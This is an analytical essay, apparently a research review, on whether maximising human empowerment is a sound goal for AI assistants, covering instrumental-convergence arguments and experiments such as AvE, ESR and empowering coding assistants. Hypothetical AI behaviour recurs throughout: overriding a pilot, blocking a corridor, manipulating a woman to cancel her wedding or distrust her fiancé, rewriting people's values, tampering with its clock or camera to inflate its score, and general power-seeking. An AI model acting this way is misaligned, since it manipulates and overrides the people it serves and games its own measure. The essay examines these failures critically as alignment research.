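The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024, in work on what he calls instrumental divergence, that some instrumental goals converge but power-seeking isn't one of them. Tarsney reports that Gallow also warns that people can make the claim that power is a convergent goal true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, but we learn nothing about the world by saying so.

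Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. His results imply that an agent may make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach a more powerful position. It certainly will if the new position expands its options in every direction and the risk is small enough.

Gallow's warning matters even more for an AI that serves people. Increasing a person's power is sure to help her if power means the ability to achieve her own ends, but the AI has to know those ends to measure it. If power instead means the range of things she could do, the AI can measure it without knowing her ends, but more of it might not help her. Cannell wants a measure that needs no detailed account of her ends and still helps nearly everyone. Neither definition guarantees both, so whether one measure can do both depends on facts about the world.

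*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests that if instrumental convergence is false, that would be good news for alignment in another way. But convergence could be strong enough to make AI dangerous and still too weak to make power a good substitute for what a person wants. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. For an AI managing a person's life, even a 75% chance of choosing the right path would be poor odds for decisions the person can't undo.

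Choices that can't be quickly reversed matter more when an agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor and a higher γ means a more patient agent. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A very patient AI would see almost no difference in power between choices that a person can quickly reverse, so the measure would guide it mainly on choices she can't.

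### Does the proxy come apart from its target?

A common objection to any simple goal for an AI is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. For example, schools that receive money for exam results teach to the exam. An AI that maximises a measure of power might likewise raise the score without helping anyone.

Cannell replies that power is an exception by construction. He argues that as an AI plans further ahead, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on one "golden path", which empowerment estimates directly. He says experiments already show this convergence happening quickly compared with a human lifetime. But the experiments he cites show only that agents driven by approximate empowerment behave usefully in simple simulated worlds. Testing convergence would require comparing those agents' plans with the best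 plans for many different goals.

His reply also addresses a different problem from the one in the objection. Planning further ahead helps if a proxy covers only the short term, but the objection is about Goodhart's law, where an optimiser finds ways to raise the score without producing what the score was meant to track.

Suppose the three endings in the fork are the same car in three colours, and the person doesn't care about colour. The path to them then has, in effect, one ending, and with a discount factor of 0.9 she favours that path 45% of the time. An AI that counts three separate endings will estimate 67.5%. If it adds colours until there are 999, its estimate rises to 89.9%, but the true figure is still 45%. Planning further ahead can't fix this, since even in the limit the true figure is only 50%. New colours are also easier to provide than new kinds of life, so an AI that optimises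 hard for the number of endings has a reason to produce a great many colours.

Cannell's other argument, from the comments, is better. Since errors in a model of changing values compound, he expects an AI that handled its uncertainty properly to end up with a very broad spread of possible future values. He argues that optimising for empowerment amounts to optimising for that spread. The two are mathematically linked, because POWER, calculated with independent and evenly spread values, is what a person could achieve on average if the AI knew nothing about her goals. Raising POWER is sensible when the AI is that ignorant.

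But an AI that has managed a woman's affairs for fifteen years isn't that ignorant. It can be unsure whether she will keep her faith and still be confident that she won't come to prefer chronic pain. Complete ignorance also depends on how finely the AI divides the world, the same problem that the 500 models of car caused for goal-attainment power. The best choice for someone with unknown goals can still be wrong for her, as it is for a quarter of goals at the fork.

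### Is power enough for a good outcome?

Even if plans for different long-run goals all started with the same steps, people could still use the power they gained in different ways. One of Cannell's commenters argues that the kind of future people build depends on the values that differ most from empowerment.

People also care about how they get power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom, in his definition, infers too quickly that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that showing AI will disempower humanity requires showing that many AIs will want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment. He concludes that neither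 the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems show this.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Cannell's proposal, which depends on power being useful to people whether or not they pursue it. But the bank example is still a problem, because an AI that robbed the bank and gave Thorstad the money would increase his power by doing something he would refuse to do himself. To avoid the robbery, the AI would have to consider the depositors' power as well as his, or know that he objects to robbery.

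## What have assistants built to empower people done in experiments?

Researchers have run small tests of whether an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal can help by increasing her power. In most of these tests, a program plays the person and pursues one goal, such as reaching a square on a grid, and the researchers count how often it succeeds. Channel capacity is slow to calculate, so most teams used faster approximations. Several of the assistants helped a great deal, but with other settings some of them stopped the simulated person from reaching the goal at all.

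### Helping without knowing the goal

A grid puzzle from 2020 comes closest to a direct comparison between empowering a person and working out what the person wants. Du and colleagues surrounded a simulated person with blocks too heavy for the person to move, and built assistants that could move the blocks into neighbouring cells. The person headed straight for a goal cell that the assistants couldn't see. One kind of assistant kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each as the person moved. The other kind, which had no such list, simulated 1,000 possible futures, counted the different arrangements of person and blocks they ended in, and acted to raise that number.

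With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, 100 trials with random goals gave these results:

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from two goals, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses from two goals, without the true one | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guesses from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
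| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Guessing worked best when the list was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the empowering assistant was far more reliable, though it took about twice as many steps as an assistant that guessed well. The averages leave out failed trials, which makes the assistant that failed half the time look better than it was.

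The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed before the trial ended at 1,000 steps. A real person would probably point at the block or complain, so the failure rates may be much lower with people who can talk. Du and colleagues noticed that switching to empowerment at that point would solve the problem, because moving the block away gives the person one more place to go. They suggested combining the two approaches.

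Their method, AvE ("assistance via empowerment"), needs a simulator of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn from watching instead. They tried several scores for the agent being helped, which they called the leader. The simplest measured how unpredictable the leader's next move is. It ranges from zero, when the leader is certain to make a particular move, to a maximum when all its possible moves are equally likely.

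They tested this score in a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. They trained a pair to cooperate, kept one as the leader, and gave it a new partner whose only reward was the leader's score. The new partner learned to help, and the leader collected about as many apples with it as with a partner rewarded for collecting apples. The score worked here because a leader waiting beside an apple for help has only one sensible move. The leader's average score was 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that moved at random.

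The second game was tag, with three pursuers chasing the leader and three helpers trying to protect it. Helpers trained to keep the leader's moves unpredictable protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. This may not be strong evidence for empowerment, because Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest the difference came from how often the two training signals change. The leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, so helpers trained on that reward rarely learn anything, while the unpredictability score changes at every step. In both games, the researchers calculated the score directly from the leader's decision rule. An assistant that had to estimate the score by watching the leader might have done worse.

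In a smaller test with no map or movement, an assistant divided three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. When it divided them at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. The failure rate was 7% to 8% for assistants that maximised the consumers' choice, and 8% for one trained on their actual preferences.

### Hovering landers and blocked corridors

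Du and colleagues also tested AvE with real people in the video game *Lunar Lander*. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very difficult. Each player had a copilot, a program that could replace the player's commands with its own. The copilot wasn't told where the flags were, so it relied on the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands.

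Even the simplified count from the grid puzzle was no use here, because a lander's position varies continuously and there are no separate states to count. The researchers instead simulated 10 random flights from each state and measured how widely the end positions varied. They trained the copilot on

reward for landing at the flags + c × variance of the end positions

where c is the weight on empowerment. This copilot was therefore not entirely ignorant of the goal. It never saw the flags, but its training reward depended on reaching them.

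Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained on the landing reward alone, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot, though meant to increase their control, steadied the craft partly by weakening their control of the side thrusters. Most players could make good use of the added stability.

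In trials with simulated pilots, steadying seemed to help some pilots much more than others. A pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 12% of games on its own, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that usually repeated its last command did about equally well with either copilot, landing in 38% and 37% of games.

As Du and colleagues raised c, the copilot did more to keep the lander stable. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and the lander never came down. Landing gives up nearly all of the empowerment score, because a lander can reach many places from the air but almost none from the ground.

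A commenter on Cannell's essay took the hovering as evidence that an AI that maximised only human empowerment would be dangerous, since a little of it helps pilots land but a lot of it stops them. Cannell replied that nearly all machine-learning systems fail with the wrong settings, and that this one worked with the right ones. He also thought the game was far too short for plans to converge on empowerment. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and a pilot who landed safely had years of life ahead on a mission, landing would be the best way to keep options open.

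The reply about settings is weak. Du and colleagues chose the value of c by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that gave the best results. They could do this only because they knew that the pilots wanted to land. An AI looking after the woman's savings and health for fifty years could not measure success this way unless somebody told it a good deal about what she wants.

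Cannell's point about the length of the game is better, but a longer look-ahead alone would not have been enough. The pilot has nothing to do after landing in this game, so the copilot rates landing poorly however far ahead it plans. His imagined mission makes landing a step towards more power, and nobody doubts that an empowering assistant would help with goals like that.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the effect of a longer look-ahead more directly by varying the assistant's discount factor and how many steps ahead it counted the leader's possible positions. In one grid, a door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. The assistant went to the switch and let the leader reach its apple when the look-ahead was long and the discount factor was high, but it did nothing useful when the look-ahead was short and the discount factor was low.

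In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow dead-end corridor, so the leader needed only a clear path. With a high discount factor and a short look-ahead, the assistant stood in the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out. When the look-ahead was long, it moved to a distant cell and left the way clear.

The corridor has few neighbouring cells, so an assistant that looks one step ahead predicts that the leader will lose options by entering it. A patient assistant counts that loss for every later step the leader would spend there, which gives it a strong reason to block the way. An assistant that looks twelve steps ahead, enough to cross the whole grid, predicts that a leader in the corridor can still walk back out and go anywhere. Entering the corridor then reduces the leader's options very little, and blocking it would only take options away.

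This result partly supports Cannell's diagnosis, since a longer look-ahead fixed the fault. It also shows that patience alone can make an assistant worse if the measure it optimizes covers only the near future. The "patient" assistant had a discount factor of 0.7, which is far from the limit in Cannell's argument. At 0.7, a benefit ten steps away counts for less than 3% of the same benefit now.

Looking further ahead did not help AvE either. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it on the same grids, it opened the door only with look-aheads of two to five steps, and it stayed out of the corridor only with one or two. Only a look-ahead of two steps worked in both grids, and the original program's setting of ten failed in both. The researchers suspect that AvE's approximation counts some of the assistant's own freedom of movement along with the leader's, an error that looking further ahead would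 not fix.

The corridor was also an easy case because the leader could come back. If the leader could never reverse a choice, even an assistant with perfect foresight would predict a permanent loss of options.

### Learning the measure from experience

AvE became less useful in larger, more complicated worlds, because a few random simulations cover very little of what could happen in them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the simulations with a measure that the assistant learns from experience. This method is called ESR, for "empowerment via successor representations".

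ESR trains a neural network on a matching task. The network receives a moment from a game and a set of later states, most of them taken from other moments, and learns to pick out the one that really followed. It does this once with information about the action the person took and once without it. If knowing the action makes the right match easier to find, the action must have influenced what happened. The assistant's reward at each moment is an estimate of

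log (probability of the later state given the person's action ÷ its probability when the action is unknown)

This is the same ratio that appears in mutual information, so a high average means the person's actions make a large difference. The method can work from images because it doesn't have to list the possible states or predict each one in detail.

Unlike the original measure, ESR uses the person's actual behavior, and the researchers call the result effective empowerment. For the woman in the hallway who nearly always goes to the kitchen, it is 0.24 bits instead of 2. This has the advantage that a string of keystrokes nobody could ever find adds nothing to the score, but freedoms people rarely use also add very little. A happily employed woman may greatly value her right to resign, but an assistant trained this way would measure almost no loss of power if she lost it.

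The researchers also prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their measure, effective empowerment. The average is over goals spread evenly across all possible states, so the guarantee may not hold for the person's actual goal. The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state from any starting point, so it doesn't cover situations involving death or anything else that can't be undone.

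In the block puzzle with two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but ended up about as good. With larger numbers of blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then turned to *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cook receiving help was a program trained to imitate human players. The scores in three kitchens were:

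| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the cook's reward | AvE | Moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the best score in every kitchen, 21% to 40% higher than random movement. The assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward never clearly beat random movement, and it did far worse in the Cramped Room. That assistant is a poor example of value learning, so the table is stronger evidence that ESR helps than that inferring people's goals doesn't help.

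In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the other cook put an onion in an empty pot, then add one to the same pot. Filling another pot that was nearly full would presumably have produced a meal sooner, but following the cook's lead made the cook's choice matter more. As in the block puzzle, the person stayed in charge, but the task took longer.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. ESR has to observe the person's actions, it learns by trial and error, and they didn't test it with real people. It also assumes that the assistant and the person share the same view of the world. The assistant calculates its reward from what it observes, so it may be able to raise the reward without helping anyone if it can limit what it sees. For example, a household robot could point its camera at the person's hands. Almost everything it saw would then depend on the person's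 actions, so their measured influence would rise even though they could do no more than before. An assistant can't do this in a game where the whole kitchen is always visible.

### Leaving decisions to the programmer

Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Programmers often find that suggestions from such tools start well but run on too long. They accept a large block of code, then have to repair the part based on a wrong assumption about what they intended.

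The training method teaches an assistant where to end its suggestions. It cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely each following piece of text is, given only the text before it. It multiplies these probabilities one by one and stops before the product falls below a threshold. The assistant then learns to suggest only the text up to that point.

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. The running product is 0.98, then about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and let the programmer write the fourth, where the program could continue in several ways.

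Predictable typing has little effective empowerment, because an observer who already knows what someone will type learns nothing from seeing it. If the assistant types the routine parts, the programmer gets sooner to the points where her choices make a difference. But Ellis and colleagues don't measure how much any choice affects the finished program. They use the unpredictability of the text as a rough upper limit on its influence, which can be much smaller than that limit, and in practice predictable text can also matter a lot. For example, the method would leave the programmer to type a variable name that is hard to predict but makes no difference, while filling in a very important security setting that is easy to predict because nearly everyone copies the same careless default.

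They first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with large language models playing the programmer and smaller models as the assistants. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and then write a little code of its own. The next table compares the share of problems solved with the empowering assistant and with the best alternative. The alternatives included the same model without extra training, with or without a limit on the length of its suggestions, and versions trained to suggest text of fixed or random lengths.

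| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with the empowering version | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

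The empowering version came first in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth is small enough that it could be chance. Ellis and colleagues highlight an average gain of 192%, but that is relative to one of the weaker trained alternatives. Their results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on the 8B Llama model: the empowering version, and the same model without the empowerment training but with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more (p = 0.015, meaning a result at least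 this favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time if people had no preference). Eleven said its suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

The empowering assistant made fewer suggestions than the other assistant, about 208 per person versus 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per accepted suggestion versus 12.9). More than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant were wrong or unwelcome, so part of the empowering assistant's appeal may have been that it interrupted people less. To address this possibility, the simulated tests included rival assistants trained to make short suggestions, but the human study had none.

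The version that people used was also much less cautious than the one in the simulated tests. Its threshold was about 6% instead of about 80%, so it could keep suggesting code long after its complete guess was more likely wrong than right. Ellis and colleagues chose this threshold because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. As with the lander, the researchers needed evidence of what people liked to decide how strongly to apply a method that was meant to work without such evidence.

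The simulated tests show that how often a programmer accepts suggestions is an unreliable sign of how much they help. With the larger Llama model as programmer and the smaller one as assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to very short ones, and 32% of those from the empowering assistant. But the programmer solved 28% of the problems with the empowering assistant and 16% with the untrained one. The human study doesn't report how many people solved their problem with each assistant, so it is good evidence that people preferred the empowering one but weak evidence that it made them more capable.

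### Short tasks and fixed goals

Goal-attainment power has been tested on a much smaller scale. Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated person in a small grid, with the person behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. It first learned how the person would act for each goal, then how to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

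The robot had to find this sequence without any reward for touching the key or the door, so the result shows that the formula can guide learning over several steps. It doesn't show that the formula is better than a cruder one, because the published results include no rival method. A plain count of the cells a person can reach would probably also favour opening the door, as it did for Franzmeyer and colleagues. The features that distinguish goal-attainment power, such as its allowance for human mistakes, hardly matter in a grid where the person only has to walk to a square. The experiment also didn't test Heitzig and Potham's predictions about how their robot would offer menus or ask for confirmation, which they worked out by hand from small mathematical models. They call for trials with real people in large, safety-critical environments, and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

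Across these experiments, assistants seriously harmed a person's goal only when they could overrule or obstruct the person. The copilot could replace a pilot's commands, and the assistant in the corridor could occupy the only entrance. A coding assistant can't do either, because a programmer who dislikes a suggestion can keep typing. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about an AI that holds someone's money or signs contracts for them. The assistants were also weaker than the people they served in most other respects. The coding assistants were smaller models than their simulated programmers, and the lander's copilot couldn't see where it was supposed to land.

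The tasks were also very short. A game of tag lasted 25 steps, and a session with a coding assistant lasted 15 minutes. Nobody in these tests had to live with an early choice for years, which is when Cannell expects empowerment to be most useful. The person's goal also stayed the same throughout, whether it was an apple, a landing site or a working program, so none of the five studies tested the advantage empowerment is supposed to have when someone changes her mind.

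Part of that advantage would be easy to test. In the block puzzle, a researcher could move the goal halfway through a trial and measure how long each assistant took to recover. An assistant that had correctly guessed the first goal might already have put blocks in the way of the second, while an empowering assistant would have no guess to undo. Even if the empowering assistant clearly recovered faster, this wouldn't test Cannell's claim about unstable values, because the new goal is just another square on a grid and the researcher decides when it moves.

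## Would the AI let people spend their power, or change what they want?

People mostly want power for the sake of something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Cannell in 2022, calls the power P and the things people want for their own sake T. His list for T includes truth, beauty, friendship, fun and kittens. People gather P to exchange it for T. An AI that cares only about P would rather they didn't make the exchange, because it leaves them with less P. Byrnes thinks such an AI would also prefer people who don't want T at all, since they would never spend their P on it.

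Byrnes explains why an AI meant to empower people might stop them from using their power. Someone who has power now is free to have less of it later, for example by spending her savings. An AI whose goal is always for people to have power later therefore has a reason to restrict what they do now, and that reason lasts as long as the goal does. The lunar lander's copilot did something similar when it hovered instead of landing.

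### What a wedding costs

Suppose the woman whose affairs the AI manages has savings of 100, which grow by 5% a year. If she spends nothing, she will have about 432 at the end of year 30. If she spends 20 on a wedding at the end of year 1, she will have about 350, because that 20 would have grown to 82. An AI that maximises her year-30 savings, as a rough stand-in for her power, will oppose the wedding, but less strongly the longer she waits:

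| When she spends 20 | Savings lost by the end of year 30 |
|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 82 |
| End of year 10 | 53 |
| End of year 20 | 33 |
| End of year 29 | 21 |
| Year 31 | 0 |

The AI would press her to put the wedding off, ideally until year 31, when her spending no longer affects its objective. By then she would be over sixty, and her parents might be dead.

By the same calculation, if she would otherwise hold the wedding, the AI could spend up to 19 of her savings today on talking her out of it and still leave her with more in year 30. Its goal gives it no reason to prefer an honest conversation about money over a campaign to make her distrust her fiancé.

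Cannell would object that savings are only part of her power. In a comment on *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, he argues that most ways of spending options convert them into other kinds of options. A wedding turns money into closer ties with friends and relatives, who may help her for decades. He accepts some exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

This would make the AI less opposed to weddings, but it would support hers only because the guests could help her later. It would have her invite her employer and leave out a dying aunt, since the aunt won't be able to help her.

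### The person, the sadist and the paperclip-maximiser

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner imagined an AI empowering an ordinary person, a pure sadist and a paperclip-maximiser, a machine from a well-known thought experiment whose only goal is to make paperclips. In his scenario, the AI would gain by persuading or rewriting each of them to want power as an end in itself, so all three would end up the same.

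Cannell replied that the AI might make each of them more patient but would have no reason to change what they ultimately want. Steiner answered that he was worried about whether their goals would still affect the world. An AI could stop them from doing so by changing the goals or by blocking them. Cannell responded that an AI that truly seeks to empower someone would also give her power over the AI, so it could not cancel the effect of her goals.

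Patience alone can produce Steiner's result. Suppose all three have a discount factor of 0.99 a year, savings that grow by 5% a year, and goals that they achieve in proportion to what they spend. Waiting another year multiplies the discounted value of spending everything by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. This is true every year, so no year is the best one to stop saving. If they keep waiting for a better year, the person, the sadist and the paperclip maximizer never spend anything on their goals.

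Most people get less enjoyment from each extra unit they spend, which changes the answer. If the woman's enjoyment each year rises with the logarithm of her spending, her best plan at the same discount factor is to spend 1% of her savings every year. An AI that counted only the savings would have her spend nothing. The two plans treat 99% of the money the same way each year, which resembles the convergence Cannell predicts for patient planners, but all the enjoyment she gets from her savings comes from the 1% they treat differently.

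### A date for handing over

Cannell's main answer to Byrnes is to give the AI a deadline. He argues that power at one time helps people get whatever they want at a sufficiently later time, so the AI needs to aim at the earlier time, not the later one. In his example, copying human minds into computers becomes possible in 2048, and people have built the AI to maximise their power in that year. It gathers power and gives it to them, and its goal doesn't cover how they spend it in 2049.

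Byrnes thinks this sounds great if it can happen, and he accepts that an AI with a stable goal of this kind would not oppose spending after the deadline. But he objects to the general plan of empowering people first and letting them spend later, because the AI could change what people want before the handover. While helping them become posthuman, it could delete their desire for T and add a desire for P. An AI that cared about their power after the handover would foresee the spending and have good reason to prevent it while it still could.

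An AI that cares only about 2048 still has a reason to do this, though a weaker one. People who want less before then will own more in 2048. The AI also doesn't care what people want afterwards. If the easiest way to keep the woman saving for decades is to make her love saving, she may reach 2048 with her fortune intact and no wish to use it.

In another example, Byrnes imagines an AI that could spend Monday either earning money to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing her to want more power, so that she acquires more from Tuesday onwards. He couldn't see how an empowerment formula would approve of the gift and reject the brainwashing, but that depends on the formula. Channel capacity measures what she could do, so wanting more power would not by itself raise her score on Tuesday. A measure based on how she actually behaves might rise, and her channel capacity would probably be higher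 a year later, because she would own more by then.

An AI could also try to exploit the deadline. In the savings example, delaying it by a year would raise the total from 432 to 454. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they are done with it, but warns that an AI could manipulate a definition of time, for instance by stopping and starting its internal clock. A public calendar would be harder to manipulate, but the AI could still borrow heavily in the last year and leave her to repay the debt in the next. Making the AI count what happens after the deadline could fix this, but it would again give the AI a stake in how she spends.

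The woman wants to marry at thirty-one and to spend next summer with her father while he is still alive. Each of these needs its own date, and a list of those dates is already a partial account of what she values. If she wanted everything after 2048, setting a deadline would require very little knowledge of her values.

### Counting power in every year

Heitzig and Potham don't use a deadline. Their AI counts people's power now and at every later time, and the formula limits how far it can trade one for the other. With a single person and one of the settings that Heitzig and Potham allow in their 2025 version, each period carries a penalty of

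2^(−2 × her power in bits)

and the AI tries to keep the total low. Ignoring discounting, 3 bits now and 3 bits later give a penalty of about 0.03, while 1 bit now and 20 bits later give 0.25. The AI would therefore choose the steady 3 bits over a plan that kept her nearly powerless until she was enormously rich.

Their formula also accounts for what the AI will do. If the AI would always refuse to pay for a wedding, then a wedding isn't among the goals she can reach, and her power is lower today. An AI can't give her a fortune, forbid her to touch it and still score her as powerful. This answers Byrnes better than a handover date does, because her freedom to spend becomes part of what the AI is trying to increase, and nobody has to tell the AI what she wants.

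It protects a single wish much less. Suppose each unit of savings makes one more goal attainable, so that she has 105 attainable goals at the end of year 1. Refusing only the wedding would leave her with 104, a loss of 0.014 bits. Paying for it would reduce her savings, and so her attainable goals, to 85, a loss of about 0.30 bits that continues every year after. An AI that foresaw the wedding would therefore preserve more of her empowerment by refusing it.

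The robot described by Heitzig and Potham forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, so it would have no particular reason to single out the wedding. But an AI that runs her affairs will probably notice that she has booked a hall. It would then have to either ignore the booking or learn that this goal matters more to her than the other 104.

### A model of short-term wants

In his comment on *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, Cannell concedes that it seems hard to do without a learned model of people's short-term wants, because people sometimes want to spend some of their options. He would pair this model with a learned discount rate, because the AI must also learn how people weigh short-term rewards against later power.

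A discount rate alone would not lead the AI to approve the wedding. With a factor of 0.95 a year, the 82 lost in year 30 counts as about 19 when she spends the money. A lower factor would shrink that loss further, but the AI would still count no gain from the wedding to offset it. For the AI to approve, the learned model would have to give the wedding some value of its own, in units the AI could compare with her later savings. It would have to do the same for everything else she might give up power to have, which means specifying values for the very things that compete with power.

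Preferences for restaurant meals should be fairly easy to model, since people buy many of them and a mistake spoils only one evening. But many of the things people give up power for, including friendship, children and faith, last for decades.

Byrnes imagines a future in which smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) are better for cooperation and trade than trust and friendship. An AI could introduce the contracts and remove people's friendly feelings, which might make people more powerful. Byrnes would still object, because he wants those feelings to survive into the distant future.

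Cannell replied that the short-term model would help to protect fun, beauty and friendship. A model that covers only a year would protect the woman's friendships this year, but it would give the AI no reason to turn down, on her behalf, a job that will take her overseas in five years and end those friendships. Its designers could extend the model to five years and then to fifty, but they would then have built the long-run model of her values that empowerment was supposed to replace.

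Byrnes suspects that if the added model of values is good enough, the empowerment goal becomes unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would often give them power anyway, as a means to that end. Cannell thinks nobody can plan well for very specific values far into the future, because uncertainty accumulates. They disagree about how far ahead a model of values can be trusted, and this may be quite different for friendship than for taste in restaurants.

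### Keeping her the same person

Cannell expects an empowering AI to preserve people's identities. To calculate the woman's future power, it has to find her in each future it predicts, and she has no power in a future where she no longer exists. He also thinks any successful scheme needs a conservative idea of who counts as human. Otherwise an AI could absorb people into itself and count its own growing power as theirs.

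Steiner objected that identity would then be only a constraint, which the AI would work around. It would still try to make the most powerful future being that counted as her. If it checked that she had kept at least 95% of her attachments and opinions, it would look for the 5% that most limited her power, perhaps starting with her generosity to the church.

The check also has to compare her with some earlier version of herself. If the AI compares her with the year before, it can remove another 5% of what remains every year, and after thirty years about 21% will be left. If it always compares her with herself at thirty, it will treat a loss of faith at forty-five as damage, even if the AI had no part in it. To allow that change and still forbid changes the AI engineers, the AI would have to consider how she came to change her mind and whether she is glad she did. A test of identity strict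 enough to protect her therefore needs a good deal of information about her values.

Cannell is right that any AI design needs a rule for who counts as a person's future self. The rule matters more for an AI that cares only about the person's power, because nothing else protects her friendships. An AI that also valued those friendships would have a reason to preserve them even if the rule were badly designed.

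### Would it be worth the AI's trouble?

Cannell answered the Monday example differently, arguing that an AI more capable than any human could create wealth for a person directly, and that this would work better than brainwashing her into creating it herself.

That argument is convincing about earning money but not about spending it. If the woman tends to spend a fifth of whatever she has, making her a thousand times richer also makes it a thousand times more valuable to talk her out of spending. A more capable AI would presumably also be better at persuading her.

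Cannell's essay also describes "using some clever words" as a fairly easy way for the AI to influence people towards greater future power. He expects that human minds could eventually become the limit on human power, and that the AI would then try to change some aspects of them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest because of instrumental convergence. But Byrnes objects that plans for power and plans for T differ when the time comes to spend that power, so Cannell can't assume convergence to answer him.

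Heitzig and Potham's design also gives the AI a reason to change people. In the 2025 version, how accurately a person chooses can depend on her situation, and they note that the AI will favour situations in which she chooses more accurately. It might make sure she sleeps well and gets clear information. It would have the same reason to alter her brain, and methods she would welcome score no higher in the formula.

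An AI that aims at people's values could also try to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models people whose preferences change and can be influenced by the AI. It finds that all eight definitions of alignment it compares either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too averse to risk. So the danger that an AI will change what people want is not, by itself, a reason to choose value specification over empowerment. The kind of influence may differ, though. An AI that satisfies preferences may do better by making people easy to please, while one that maximises people's power may do better by making them reluctant to spend it.

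### Choices she can't take back

Some things people value consist of giving up options. Cannell has a good answer when giving up one option protects others. For example, a person who cuts off her access to an addictive drug will probably have more choices later. But that answer doesn't cover a nun who takes a vow of poverty, since she gives up wealth for good and isn't trying to gain other options. An AI that aimed only to increase her power would try to keep the vow revocable, even though she meant it to be permanent.

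The commenter JenniferRM raised the most extreme case. She imagined spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then deciding that she no longer consented to live in this world. She would want to end her life, probably with a ceremony and some art. How would an AI that maximised her power respond?

Cannell agreed that an AI devoted solely to JenniferRM's power would never want her to give up. He suggested that by then she might be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered, and that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would hardly affect humanity's total power. In the second case, her freedom would depend on how little she contributed to that total. JenniferRM answered that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the design had already failed. She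 added that the AI would resist even a slight reduction in her power, so the problem isn't limited to death.

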